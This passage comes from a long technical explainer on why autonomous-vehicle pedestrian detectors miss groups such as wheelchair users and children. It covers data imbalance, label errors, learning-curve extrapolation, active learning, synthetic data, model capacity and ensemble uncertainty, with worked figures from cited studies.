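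Scores that stay near 0.35 in every run don't rule out the training procedure as the cause either, because all the runs share the same regularisation, training length and weighting of examples. To test for this, the engineers have to change one setting at a time. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had a detector that did poorly on one slice of the data, bicycles partly hidden by people. Further training on all the bicycle images raised average precision on bicycles from 27.2% to 28.6%. Giving more weight to the images that matched the slice raised it to 33.6%, with no new images and no change of architecture. These figures cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much detection of the partly hidden ones improved.

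It makes sense to run the seed test first, because the other two depend on it. If changing the seed alone moves the miss rate on wheelchair users by five points, the engineers can't tell whether a three-point improvement after adding data came from the data or the seed.

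## Training data and the effect of adding more

If retraining on more examples lowers the error on wheelchair users, the team still has to decide what to collect, how much, and how far to trust the labels. Those decisions depend on how a training set shapes a detector. Training minimises the average loss over all the examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size:

$$L=\sum_g \pi_g L_g$$

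Here $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s share of the examples and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group. Among the adult pedestrians and wheelchair users in nuScenes, the 503 wheelchair boxes make up 0.24% of the examples. Suppose both groups start with the same loss. A parameter change that halves the loss on wheelchair users then increases the overall loss if it raises the loss on adults by more than 0.12%. A large network can often improve on both groups, but where they conflict, training favours the adults.

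### Coverage and long tails

Even a huge dataset can contain very little data on some combinations of conditions. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes 8,192 hours of NVIDIA recordings from more than ten countries. About 9% of the data come from night driving, 4% from rural roads and 5% from snow or ice. If these conditions were independent, only about an hour and a half would show a snowy or icy rural road at night, and that footage might well include no wheelchair users.

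Counting like this works only for conditions that someone has listed. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the list systematically. Experts write an ontology, a structured description of a domain and the ways its members vary, and compare every training image with it to find gaps. The paper's test case is emergency vehicles. The method can't flag a variation that the experts never thought of, such as a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The number of combinations is also a problem, because ten features with three values each give 59,049.

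A class that seems to have enough training examples can also have too few of a particular subtype. Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues (2022) collected recordings of about 12,000 vehicles at the self-driving company Aurora for *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing*. About 400 of the vehicles (3.4%) were emergency vehicles, of which 80% were police cars and 6.6%, or about 27, were ambulances. A classifier trained on this data could do well on emergency vehicles overall but recognize ambulances poorly.

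Some specialised datasets cover wheelchair users. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with over 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, all from indoor settings such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) adds more than 28,000 images in nine categories for traffic research. At its maximum rate of 15 frames per second, those images amount to only about half an hour of video, so the image count is a poor guide to how many different people or streets a detector would learn from.

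### Label errors and accidental cues

Wrong labels limit the score that a detector can learn. Take a set of images that the network cannot tell apart, and suppose annotators marked a pedestrian in a fraction $q$ of them. If the network gives them all the score $s$, the usual loss averages

$$-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=q$. If every image contains a wheelchair user in the dark and the annotators overlooked 30% of them, the best score under this loss is 0.7. More recordings labelled in the same way would bring the score closer to 0.7, however many the team added. For missing labels alone to explain a score of 0.35, annotators would have had to overlook 65% of such people.

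Even with correct labels, a detector can also learn to rely on the wrong cue if something else in the picture usually accompanies the object. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* warns that classifiers trained on web images may memorise the texture of particular wheelchairs or the backgrounds of the photographs, so it tests them on 467 photographs collected separately from the training data. A detector trained on hospital recordings might similarly use corridors as a cue for wheelchairs, and more pictures from the same hospital would strengthen that association.

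Aurora's classifier for emergency vehicles with flashing lights seems to have had a problem of this kind. Its difficult false alarms usually involved other lights: the brake lights of queuing cars, construction vehicles, or the sun reflecting off something. The classifier had apparently come to rely too much on bright lights. The remedy is to add counterexamples, here bright lights on ordinary vehicles, because more pictures of police cars would not reduce that reliance.

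### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

The clearest evidence of unequal detection concerns children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in images from four driving datasets, then ran eight existing detectors on the images. On average, the miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
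|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| CSP, a pedestrian specialist | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The two most accurate detectors, Faster R-CNN and a closely related detector, had the largest relative gaps, each missing about five times as large a share of the children as of the adults. At night, average miss rates rose to 37.7% for adults and 63.2% for children, although the figure for children is based on only about 70 children. Differences by gender and skin tone were much smaller, at 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points overall, but at night the miss rate was 3.4 points higher for women than for men.

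*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that all 24 of the top-performing methods it tested missed children more often than adults, and it offered two explanations. Children are scarce in the data, partly because they are at school when many recordings are made. They are also smaller and move in more varied ways, which makes them harder to detect. Li and colleagues left out people under 50 pixels tall, but the remaining children still tended to have smaller bounding boxes than the adults. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help separate the two explanations. If the gap disappeared, a higher-resolution camera might help more than adding pictures of children.

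It's unclear whether the newest detectors still have this gap. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) describes detection of children as still limited, but in its review of earlier work. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that YOLO11, a recent general-purpose detector, detected 82% to 83% of people across gender and ethnic groups in one dataset. That comparison did not cover age.

Newer detectors do treat pedestrians unequally in other ways. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors were biased against people with parallel legs, people with straight elbows and people seen from the side, as a driver sees someone crossing the road. Scarcity can't easily explain all of this, since 75% of the pedestrians had straight elbows.

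Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. For the most accurate detector, at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 5.7 points higher when the left hip was hidden and 3.5 points higher when the left wrist was hidden. People with a hidden hip probably had more of their body hidden overall, so the hip itself may not account for the whole increase. The result is still a concern for wheelchair users, whose chairs can hide their hips and legs.

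### Estimating how much more data a model needs

Error usually falls quickly with the first examples and then more and more slowly. The standard formula for this learning curve is a power law with a floor:

$$e(n)=\epsilon_\infty+\beta n^{-c}$$

Here $n$ is the amount of training data, $\epsilon_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, and $\beta$ and $c$ set the height and steepness of the curve. With $c=0.4$, doubling the data removes about 24% of the error above $\epsilon_\infty$. The remaining error, $\epsilon_\infty$, includes both noise and error from whatever the model class cannot represent.

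Naumann and colleagues fitted this formula to a network that predicts the car's own path from camera images. They trained it on ten datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours and measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from the real one. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the fit gave $\epsilon_\infty=0.543$, $\beta=1.358$ and $c=0.396$. At 8,192 hours the predicted error is therefore

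$$0.543+1.358\times 8192^{-0.396}=0.543+0.038=0.581$$

Suppose the team wants to reduce this by 5%, to 0.552. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.358}{0.552-0.543}\right)^{1/0.396}\approx 300{,}000\text{ hours}$$

when the differences are carried to four decimal places. This is about 36 times the existing data. Naumann and colleagues put the additional requirement at 273,000 hours, and at about 4,000 hours for a 1% improvement. Even unlimited data could reduce the error by only 6.6%, because the rest lies below the floor. The answer is also very sensitive to the fit. If the floor were 0.553, the target would be out of reach altogether.

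To test such extrapolations on data they already had, the researchers fitted curves to datasets of up to 2,048 hours. They estimated that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours. The estimate for turns was even lower, at 2,789 hours, while the estimate for lane changes was too high, at 10,000. Turns made up only 5.2% of the data and lane changes 3%, so an overall curve mostly describes driving straight ahead. A team that cares about a rare group, such as wheelchair users, therefore needs to fit a separate curve for that group.

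Small errors in a predicted score become large errors in the estimate of how much data is needed, because the curve is nearly flat where teams most want to extrapolate. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier of everyday photographs that needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Four formulas fitted to 600,000 images predicted its accuracy to within 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

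They then simulated data collection for a nuScenes detector, starting with 10% of the training set. When they used a power law to set how much to collect in a single round, they could end up with as little as 56% of the data they needed. With five rounds, refitting the curve after each, they reached their targets. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) found that a two-piece power law, with one piece for small datasets and one for larger ones, gave better estimates in most cases. Forecasts from either method still need to be checked against new results.

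Recent results for perception also show diminishing returns. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Waymo detectors on up to 50 million driving examples that combined lidar, camera and radar. More data always reduced the loss, but the gains shrank, and the results did not follow the simple power laws familiar from language models. The Waymo team suspects this is because much of driving is repetitive, even across separate recordings, and because a model produced most of the labels.

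One of their comparisons supports the second suspicion. A medium-sized detector trained only on data from Waymo's public benchmark scored 66.8 on it. Training the detector first on the 50 million examples raised the score to 71.5, and adding a stage with 600,000 segments labelled by people raised it to 75.7. The labelled set was about one-eightieth the size of the larger set and raised the score almost as much, though the detector had already trained on the larger set, which may have helped.

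An accurate learning curve can also mislead if it tracks prediction error rather than driving performance. When Naumann and colleagues let their networks steer a simulated car, the distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre, although prediction error on recorded drives was still falling at 8,192 hours. They attribute this partly to the recordings, in which good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the networks had little chance to learn how to recover.

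### NVIDIA's trial of active learning

All these forecasts assume that the new data resemble the old. Active learning instead uses the current model to choose which unlabelled images people should label next. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020), an influential early test on driving data, describes a large-scale system built at NVIDIA. An ensemble of six detectors scored each image by the mutual information between its members, which measures their disagreement. The images with the highest scores went into the training set, and the cycle repeated.

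In the main experiment, the researchers started with 100,000 random images from a pool of about 850,000 and added 200,000 in each of three rounds. They used a version of average precision that also averages over object sizes.

| Final training set | Different images | Overall score | People | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, repeats allowed | 402,000 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| Selected, no repeats | 700,000 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 58.0 |
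| Random | 700,000 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| Everything | 850,000 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 55.6 |

A detector trained on a carefully chosen half of the data beat one trained on the full dataset, even though the full dataset contained all 402,000 of the chosen images. The selection system could pick the same difficult image more than once, and its training set ended up with about 300,000 repeats. Without repeats, selection beat random choice by 3.2 points after one round and by only 0.3 after three. Much of the final advantage therefore seems to come from weighting difficult images more heavily, which a team could try on data it has already labelled.

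Counting images also understates the labelling work. In a separate comparison of selection methods, the images chosen because an ensemble's models disagreed on them contained 4.77 million boxes, against 3.70 million for random images. The score was 75.3 with ensemble selection and 73.4 with random selection. Replacing the ensemble with dropout sampling lowered the score to 72.0, worse than random selection.

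The second experiment was closer to real use. NVIDIA wanted to improve the detection of people and bicycles at night, and had a reference detector whose 850,000 training images included few such scenes. From two million unlabelled night images, an ensemble of eight detectors chose 19,000 and human experts chose another 19,000. The researchers set aside a tenth of each selection for testing and added the rest of each selection separately to the original training data. They repeated the split three times. The table gives the average improvement over the reference detector.

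| Test images | Object | Experts' selection | Ensemble's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | People | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| From both selections | Bicycles | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| From the experts' selection only | People | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| From the experts' selection only | Bicycles | +2.28 | +3.18 |

In detecting people, the ensemble's large advantage almost vanishes on the test images that experts chose, so it must come from the half of the combined test set that the ensemble itself selected. The ensemble may have found a kind of difficult image that the experts overlooked, or each selection may mainly prepare a detector for more images of the same sort. A random sample of night driving would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but neither test set was random.

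The test on the experts' images may in turn be biased in the experts' favour. They tended to pick runs of neighbouring frames from a single video, and the study does not mention keeping such frames together when splitting off the test set. The experts' training data may therefore have contained near-copies of the test images.

Haussmann and colleagues also report one figure inconsistently. The experts' gain for people is 1.1 in their text, which makes the ensemble's gain three times as large, but 0.74 in their table, which makes it 4.4 times as large. On the original test set, the retrained detectors performed about the same as the reference detector. The researchers concluded that this test set did not represent all real conditions, which is plausible because the original data contained few night scenes. This means, however, that the evidence for the improvement comes entirely from images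 that people or a model had selected.

The trial supports collecting data for a known weakness, since the ensemble's selection and the experts' selection both improved performance at night. For bicycles, the ensemble's selection did better even on test images the experts chose. For people, the claim that it beat the experts' selection several times over depends on who chose the test images.

### Mining, labelling and retraining

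Active learning works best as a continuing process, because each retrained model makes different mistakes. Aurora uses this process for its emergency-vehicle classifier. The team runs the current classifier over newly collected recordings and picks out every event classified as flashing emergency lights. Annotators then label all of these events. Correct detections provide more examples of a rare class, and false alarms provide counterexamples, such as brake lights. The team adds both to the dataset, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

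Fan and colleagues report that varying how they cropped emergency vehicles out of the existing images raised the F1 score, which combines missed vehicles and false alarms, by 3.1% relative to a well-tuned baseline. Adding mined data, which nearly doubled the number of vehicles, brought the total gain to 5.7%. When the classifier was set to find 80% of the active emergency vehicles, the share of its detections that were correct rose by 10.4% relative to the baseline. The retrained classifier also correctly classified the difficult lights that the baseline had misclassified.

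However, the cycle only collects events that the classifier reports. If the classifier misses an ambulance, the recording never reaches the annotators, so the next classifier may well miss it too. Finding such cases requires another source of information. For example, a microphone that picks up a siren could flag the recording, although Fan and colleagues note that wind makes this unreliable at speed. For a missed wheelchair user, the trigger might be a safety driver braking when the software has detected no reason to. A team can also stage the scenes it needs, as Waymo did with school buses.

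### Selection methods since 2020

The NVIDIA system used detectors' own uncertainty estimates, and most later methods do the same. In *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning*, Greer, Antoniussen and colleagues (2024) chose nuScenes frames by the entropy of a detector's class predictions. This beat random selection in most cases and narrowed the gap between common and rare classes. Choosing frames well matters because labelling is slow. They estimate that 40 hours of work covers about 2.5% of the objects in nuScenes, so one person would need most of a year to label the whole dataset. That estimate uses an average of published labelling speeds, which differ by a factor of more than 70.

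Selecting training data by uncertainty can yield many near-copies of one difficult scene, or objects that nobody could identify. Haussmann and colleagues reduced the first problem by also requiring the chosen images to differ from one another. With 10,000 images per round, this raised the score from 70.4 to as much as 71.3, compared with 69.7 for random choice. The second problem appeared in the Waymo rare-example study, where selecting by disagreement alone did no better than random choice on large vehicles until the researchers filtered out the hard objects.

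A detector's uncertainty also can't reveal its confident errors. *Generative Verification* (Zhang and Gong, 2026) addresses this with a second model that is not given the detector's confidence score. This model describes what the pixels inside a predicted box show, several times from different random starting points. If the detector reports "traffic cone" with a score of 0.98 and the descriptions repeatedly disagree, the image goes near the front of the labelling queue. A badly placed box also fails the check, because its pixels don't show the object properly.

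On a large collection of everyday photographs, this method gained about one point of average precision per round. Its advantage was largest in the early rounds, when confident errors are most common, and methods that select varied examples overtook it in later rounds on a second dataset. Zhang and Gong did not compare it with the newest alternatives. The second model can only check boxes that the detector proposes, so it cannot find a wheelchair user who has no box. It also needs its own labelled training examples, and may fail on the same unusual wheelchairs as the detector.

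*PAD* (2026), which deals with models that choose a car's path, argues that a recording's rarity and difficulty cannot establish what it will add to a particular model. The argument also applies to detectors, since a rare object may already be easy for the model to detect and a difficult one may be impossible. Rarity is still a useful first guess. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding random ones. But the only direct test of a batch's value is to train the model on it and measure its performance on the failing group again.

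### Real, simulated and generated data

Real recordings show the world as the vehicle's sensors will see it, but they are expensive and contain few dangerous events. *WheelPose* (2024) points out that problems with travel, recruitment and communication also often make it hard for people with disabilities, including wheelchair users, to take part in data collection. It instead simulates images of wheelchair users in motion, adds them to the training data of a model that estimates body posture, and tests the model on images of real wheelchair users.

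Simulation makes labelling easy because the software records where it places each person. It can render the same wheelchair user at every distance, by day and by night, which would help to break accidental links between wheelchairs and backgrounds. But the labels also include people who are completely hidden by darkness or a parked van, and training on those labels would teach the detector to report people where the image shows no sign of them. The detector can also learn to rely on simulated textures and lighting as accidental cues.

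Generative models can produce more realistic pictures, but it is less certain that the pictures match their labels. *FPD-Drive* (2026) used one to fill a gap in the training data of a path planner. People specified the layout of the road and objects, a model generated matching video, and a second model evaluated the output. Of the 158,800 generated scenes, 157,000 showed left or right turns, which were scarce among the roughly 240,000 original scenes. A video generator trained on few examples of wheelchairs may draw them wrongly or draw the same one repeatedly, in which case hundreds of generated images would add very little variety.

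*WheelPose* concerns body posture and *FPD-Drive* concerns planning, so neither shows how many synthetic examples of wheelchair users would improve a driving detector as much as one real example. Aurora's results suggest first varying the crops of existing images, which requires no new images, because this improved the classifier about as much as adding mined data did afterwards. The test has to use real people the model has never seen, whatever the source of the training images.

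### When more data does not help

Some failures persist no matter how much data a team collects. More data can't make a hard object clearer, and labels tend to be least accurate for such objects. Haussmann and colleagues mention that poor light and low contrast made the night images difficult for annotators too, so a collection of hard cases may contain a high share of labeling errors.

A large amount of new data can also leave out the conditions in which the detector fails, for instance if it fails only at night and all the new recordings are from daytime. Before paying for labels, engineers can compare a small sample of the new data with the failing cases on lighting, distance, type of wheelchair and how much of the person is visible. If the sample doesn't match, a larger batch from the same source probably won't either.

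Finally, the model may be unable to represent the distinction it needs to learn. Suppose a detector shrinks its images so much that a distant wheelchair user and a bollard produce identical features, and one in ten such objects is a person. The best score it can give any of them is 0.1, just as missing labels limited the score to 0.7, and a million more examples would only make the 0.1 more exact. NVIDIA's path predictor had a milder form of this problem. Naumann and colleagues found that a larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's performance with 8,192 hours.

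## Model class and capacity, and the effect of changing them

When a detector produces identical features for a distant wheelchair user and a bollard, the team has to change the detector itself. The team can change the model class by choosing another architecture or kind of input, or keep the design and raise its capacity with more or wider layers. Either change alters both the detector's error rate and the usual measures of uncertainty. These measures sometimes change for reasons unrelated to what the detector has learned, so a lower uncertainty reading after an upgrade is hard to interpret.

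### What an architecture learns easily

Large networks can in theory approximate almost any function, so the choice of model class matters mainly because it affects which functions training finds from a realistic amount of data. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a wheel on the left also responds to one on the right. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It can represent similar functions, but it has to learn that neighbouring patches usually belong together.

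In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using images whose true class probabilities they knew. They trained a separate normalising flow (the kind of density model the Waymo researchers used to find rare objects) on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then generated new images from each flow. A flow gives the exact density of any image under its class, so Bayes' rule yields the true probability of each class for every generated image. The gap between those probabilities and a classifier's output is the classifier's actual epistemic error.

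| Training images | ResNet-18 (convolutional) | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 |

The transformer started ahead and then stalled. It has about seven times as many parameters as the other network, so lack of capacity was not its problem. The two networks differed little in accuracy. With 50,000 images they classified 97.7% and 97.0% correctly, where the best possible was 99.8%. The result may not extend to convolutional networks in general, because the same paper reports that epistemic error fell much more slowly for the larger ResNet-50. At the fitted rate, a hundred times as much data would remove only about 16% of ResNet-50's epistemic error.

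Engineers usually judge capacity by the number of parameters, but this is only a rough guide to how complicated a function the model can fit. Testing whether the model can fit the failing examples is a more direct check.

### Changes that make a distinction learnable

Input resolution is the simplest case. An object of height $H$ at distance $d$ is $fH/d$ pixels tall in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With $f=1{,}200$, a wheelchair user who is 1.3 metres tall when seated is 26 pixels tall at 60 metres. Suppose the detector halves the image's width and height before processing it, reducing the person's height to 13 pixels. If its finest feature map has one cell for every 8 pixels, the person is less than two cells high, and little detail of the wheels remains.

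Write $x$ for the full image, $T(x)$ for the shrunken one and $Y$ for the correct label. A detector that receives only $T(x)$ must give the same answer for any two images that shrink to the same thing, so its average loss can't fall below the entropy of $Y$ given $T(x)$. Going back to the full image can lower this limit by

$$H(Y\mid T(X))-H(Y\mid X)=I(Y;X\mid T(X))$$

which is the information about the label that the shrinking threw away. If one in ten of the smudges is a person, the limit is 0.325. If the full image settles the question, the limit drops to zero. The old detector would probably report the 0.325 as aleatoric uncertainty, because the smudges in its training set really do have mixed labels, even though the camera recorded the wheels perfectly well.

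Other distinctions need several frames. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) points out that an e-scooter rider can look like a pedestrian from afar but travel as fast as a cyclist. In the half second between two labelled nuScenes frames, someone walking at 5 km/h moves 0.7 metres and a rider at 20 km/h moves 2.8 metres. A network that receives both frames and the car's own movement can learn this difference, but one that receives one frame at a time has to rely on the scooter being visible.

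Fusing camera and lidar gives a detector information that a camera alone doesn't provide. A camera-only detector can mistake a life-size photograph on the back of a bus for a real person, but the lidar returns show a flat surface. Lidar also supplies its own light, which helps on an unlit road. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* notes that water droplets interfere with lidar in heavy rain, while glare and fog impair cameras. A fused detector therefore has to learn which sensor to rely on in each of these conditions, and it needs training examples from all of these conditions to do so.

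These changes make a distinction learnable, but the new detector still needs labelled examples of wheelchair users at 60 metres to learn it. The team can reuse its old labels only if it kept the full-size images, the neighbouring frames and the lidar record that go with them.

### Bias and variance as capacity grows

According to the classical account, extra capacity lowers bias and raises variance, so the best model is somewhere in the middle. Linear regression shows this exactly. Suppose a model has $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. As long as $p$ is less than $n-1$, the variance that this noise causes in new predictions averages

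$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

With 100 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, this is 0.11 for 10 parameters and 10 for 90 parameters, because the larger model fits the noise.

Once there are more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and the result depends on which one training reaches. Suppose the only example requires $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$. The settings (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, ends at (1, 1) if it starts from zero, because that solution has the smallest sum of squares. If ten parameters had to sum to 2 instead, each would be 0.2, and the sum of squares would fall from 2 to 0.4. The additional parameters let training fit the same example with a less steep function. In the regression example, the variance is now $\sigma^2 n/(p-n-1)$, which falls as $p$ grows.

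| Parameters (100 examples) | Variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Researchers call this pattern double descent, because test error often falls, rises and then falls again as capacity grows. The second fall explains how a network with far more parameters than examples can still work well. Extra capacity still has a drawback, because choosing the smallest solution pulls predictions towards zero, which adds bias.

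Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a case between linear regression and real networks, in which hidden units stay at random settings and training adjusts only the last layer. They proved that an infinite ensemble of such networks, each with more units than there are training examples, makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The spread between members therefore measures how far each one is from the infinitely wide network, and so how much a prediction would change with more capacity. It may not reflect missing data at all. Their experiments with fully trained networks on house prices showed a similar but weaker pattern.

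### Detector families and sizes compared

Published scores for detectors usually come from different training runs, so comparisons that hold the data and settings fixed are more useful. Rasch and Pai trained the largest versions of three detectors on the same street images from Gothenburg, for the same number of passes and at almost the same resolution. No scene had frames in both the training and test data. RF-DETR, a transformer, reached a mean average precision of 0.726. YOLO11, which predicts boxes without first proposing regions, reached 0.687, and Faster R-CNN reached 0.580. But YOLO11 did best on small pedestrians and small cyclists, so a team that needs to detect distant people might prefer it. The three detectors also started from different pretrained parameters, so their architectures may not account for all of the difference in scores.

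Models rank differently on other datasets. In Mahin and colleagues' bad-weather tests, the older transformer DETR did much worse than Faster R-CNN. In one comparison, its average precision on people was 0.14, against 0.39 for Faster R-CNN. In *Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation* (2026), the transformer RT-DETR was both slower and less accurate than medium-sized YOLO models. In the same benchmark, the largest YOLOv5 had 53 million parameters, 21 times as many as the smallest, but its average precision was only 0.043 higher.

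The evidence on shift is also mixed. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) corrupted everyday photographs with increasing severity and found that three YOLO generations and RT-DETR all declined in much the same way. *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* (2026) found RT-DETR consistently more robust to poor light and weather. The paper suggests that a transformer, which compares distant parts of an image, depends less on fine local texture. This is plausible, but the study did not isolate the effect.

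Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared an image classifier of 22,000 parameters with one of 1.2 million. The large one was more accurate (72% against 42%) but had a higher calibration error (0.110 against 0.013). The small network's calibration error was low simply because its average confidence was close to its overall accuracy, so comparing the two on calibration error alone would make the large network look worse despite its higher accuracy.

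Some rankings may reflect labelling habits more than perception. When *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-evaluated detectors on corrected KITTI labels, the scores of models fine-tuned on KITTI dropped sharply, while those of detectors that accept any class name as text improved. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to leave out. These comparisons show no general advantage for any model family, so a team has to compare the candidates on its own failing group.

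### Large pretrained vision models

Many teams now change the model class by starting from a large pretrained network. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers that learned general-purpose features from enormous image collections without human labels. An engineer can freeze such a network and train only a small detector on top. The detector then has much less to learn from the engineer's own examples, because features for wheels, limbs and seats may already exist. Starting from a pretrained network is also the usual fix for the problem in the animal experiment, where a transformer without pretraining stalled.

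*DINOv3* (2025) reports a detector of this kind with 100 million trainable parameters. The detector set a new record on a standard collection of everyday photographs while the underlying network stayed frozen, and its lead was especially large on a version of the test with six kinds of shift. In *Beyond Boundaries* (2025), which adapts detectors to new surroundings without access to their original training data, performance rose steadily with the size of the DINOv2 model that guided the adaptation.

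Pretraining, unlike larger size, also seems to improve calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that networks trained from scratch tended to become worse calibrated as they grew. A transformer that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) used a pretrained image generator to build a detector that was better calibrated than a Faster R-CNN baseline on BDD100K and on German city streets.

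*The Constant Eye* (2026) freezes DINOv3, a pretrained network, inside a driving system so that the visual features can't adapt to accidental cues when the planner is trained. The drawback of freezing is that the small detector on top can't recover details missing from the frozen features, such as the wheels of a distant wheelchair.

### What the vehicle can run

A detector that performs well in the laboratory may be too slow to run in a car. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and, in a transformer that compares every patch with every other, multiplies the number of comparisons by 16. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) discusses this conflict between resolution and computation in three-dimensional detection, which needs high resolution. It describes one method of transferring DINOv2 features as impractical for that task because of the computing power and memory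 it requires.

*Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection* timed detectors on a Jetson Nano, a small, inexpensive computer. The smallest YOLOv8 ran at 15 to 26 frames per second, RT-DETR at about 8 and Faster R-CNN at about 4. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres between frames with RT-DETR and 3.1 metres with Faster R-CNN. Automotive computers are far more powerful, but they also have to process several cameras and run the planning software.

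Processing time also counts towards the reaction time in the stopping-distance formula, so a detector that recognises a wheelchair user from slightly further away can lose that advantage if it takes longer to run. At 50 km/h, an extra 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance. A model that is too slow to run in the car can still be useful outside it, as the multi-frame labeller in the Waymo study was.

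### Epistemic collapse

If the team finds a larger detector that fits, and its ensemble disagrees less than the old one did, they can't safely conclude that the new detector has learned more. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) showed why in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, and varied both the width of the networks and the number of training images. They expected disagreement to be greatest for large networks trained on few images, since these can fit the data in the most ways.

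On digits, disagreement among the ensemble's networks fell as the networks grew. On photographs, it dipped in the region where the researchers expected a peak. For a given training set, larger networks were generally more accurate, with no drop from overfitting. But when large networks had few training images, the ensemble disagreed less about pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes, than about familiar photographs, so it was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. The same happened with small networks and plenty of data, which the researchers could not explain. Detection worked well with large networks and plenty of data.

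It is questionable whether disagreement should grow with model size. In the regression example, variance falls once the parameters outnumber the training examples. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, add that many parameter settings describe the same function, as when two hidden units swap places, so extra parameters don't have to add new hypotheses. In their experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers. In convolutional networks of 12 to 60 million parameters, it stayed flat with dropout and rose with another approximate Bayesian method. The direction of the trend therefore depends partly on how uncertainty is measured. Low measured uncertainty is alarming where the model plainly lacks knowledge, but a decrease with size is not alarming in itself.

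The problem also occurs in smaller models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that standard-sized networks for graph data, such as traffic sensors linked by roads, converged to nearly the same function from different starting points. They continued to agree under distribution shift, even as their errors grew.

### Kirsch's ensembles of ensembles

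Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation that begins with a simple construction. Take several ensembles of $M$ networks each, average the predictions within each ensemble, and measure how much the ensembles disagree with one another. If $p_{ij}$ is the prediction of network $j$ in ensemble $i$, then that ensemble predicts

$$\bar p_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_{ij}\;\longrightarrow\;p^*\quad\text{as } M\to\infty$$

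where $p^*$ is the average over every network that training could have produced. All the ensembles approach the same $p^*$. The entropy of their combined prediction and the average of their separate entropies both approach $H(p^*)$, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, approaches zero. The individual networks still disagree as much as ever. By the chain rule of information theory,

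$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between ensembles}}+I_{\text{within ensembles}}$$

and the averaging moves disagreement from the first term on the right to the second, where an observer who sees only the ensembles' outputs can't detect it.

Suppose each network is equally likely to give a pedestrian a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. The total disagreement over many networks is 0.495, which splits as follows, up to rounding.

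| Networks per ensemble | Between ensembles | Within ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.380 |
| 16 | 0.026 | 0.469 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.491 |

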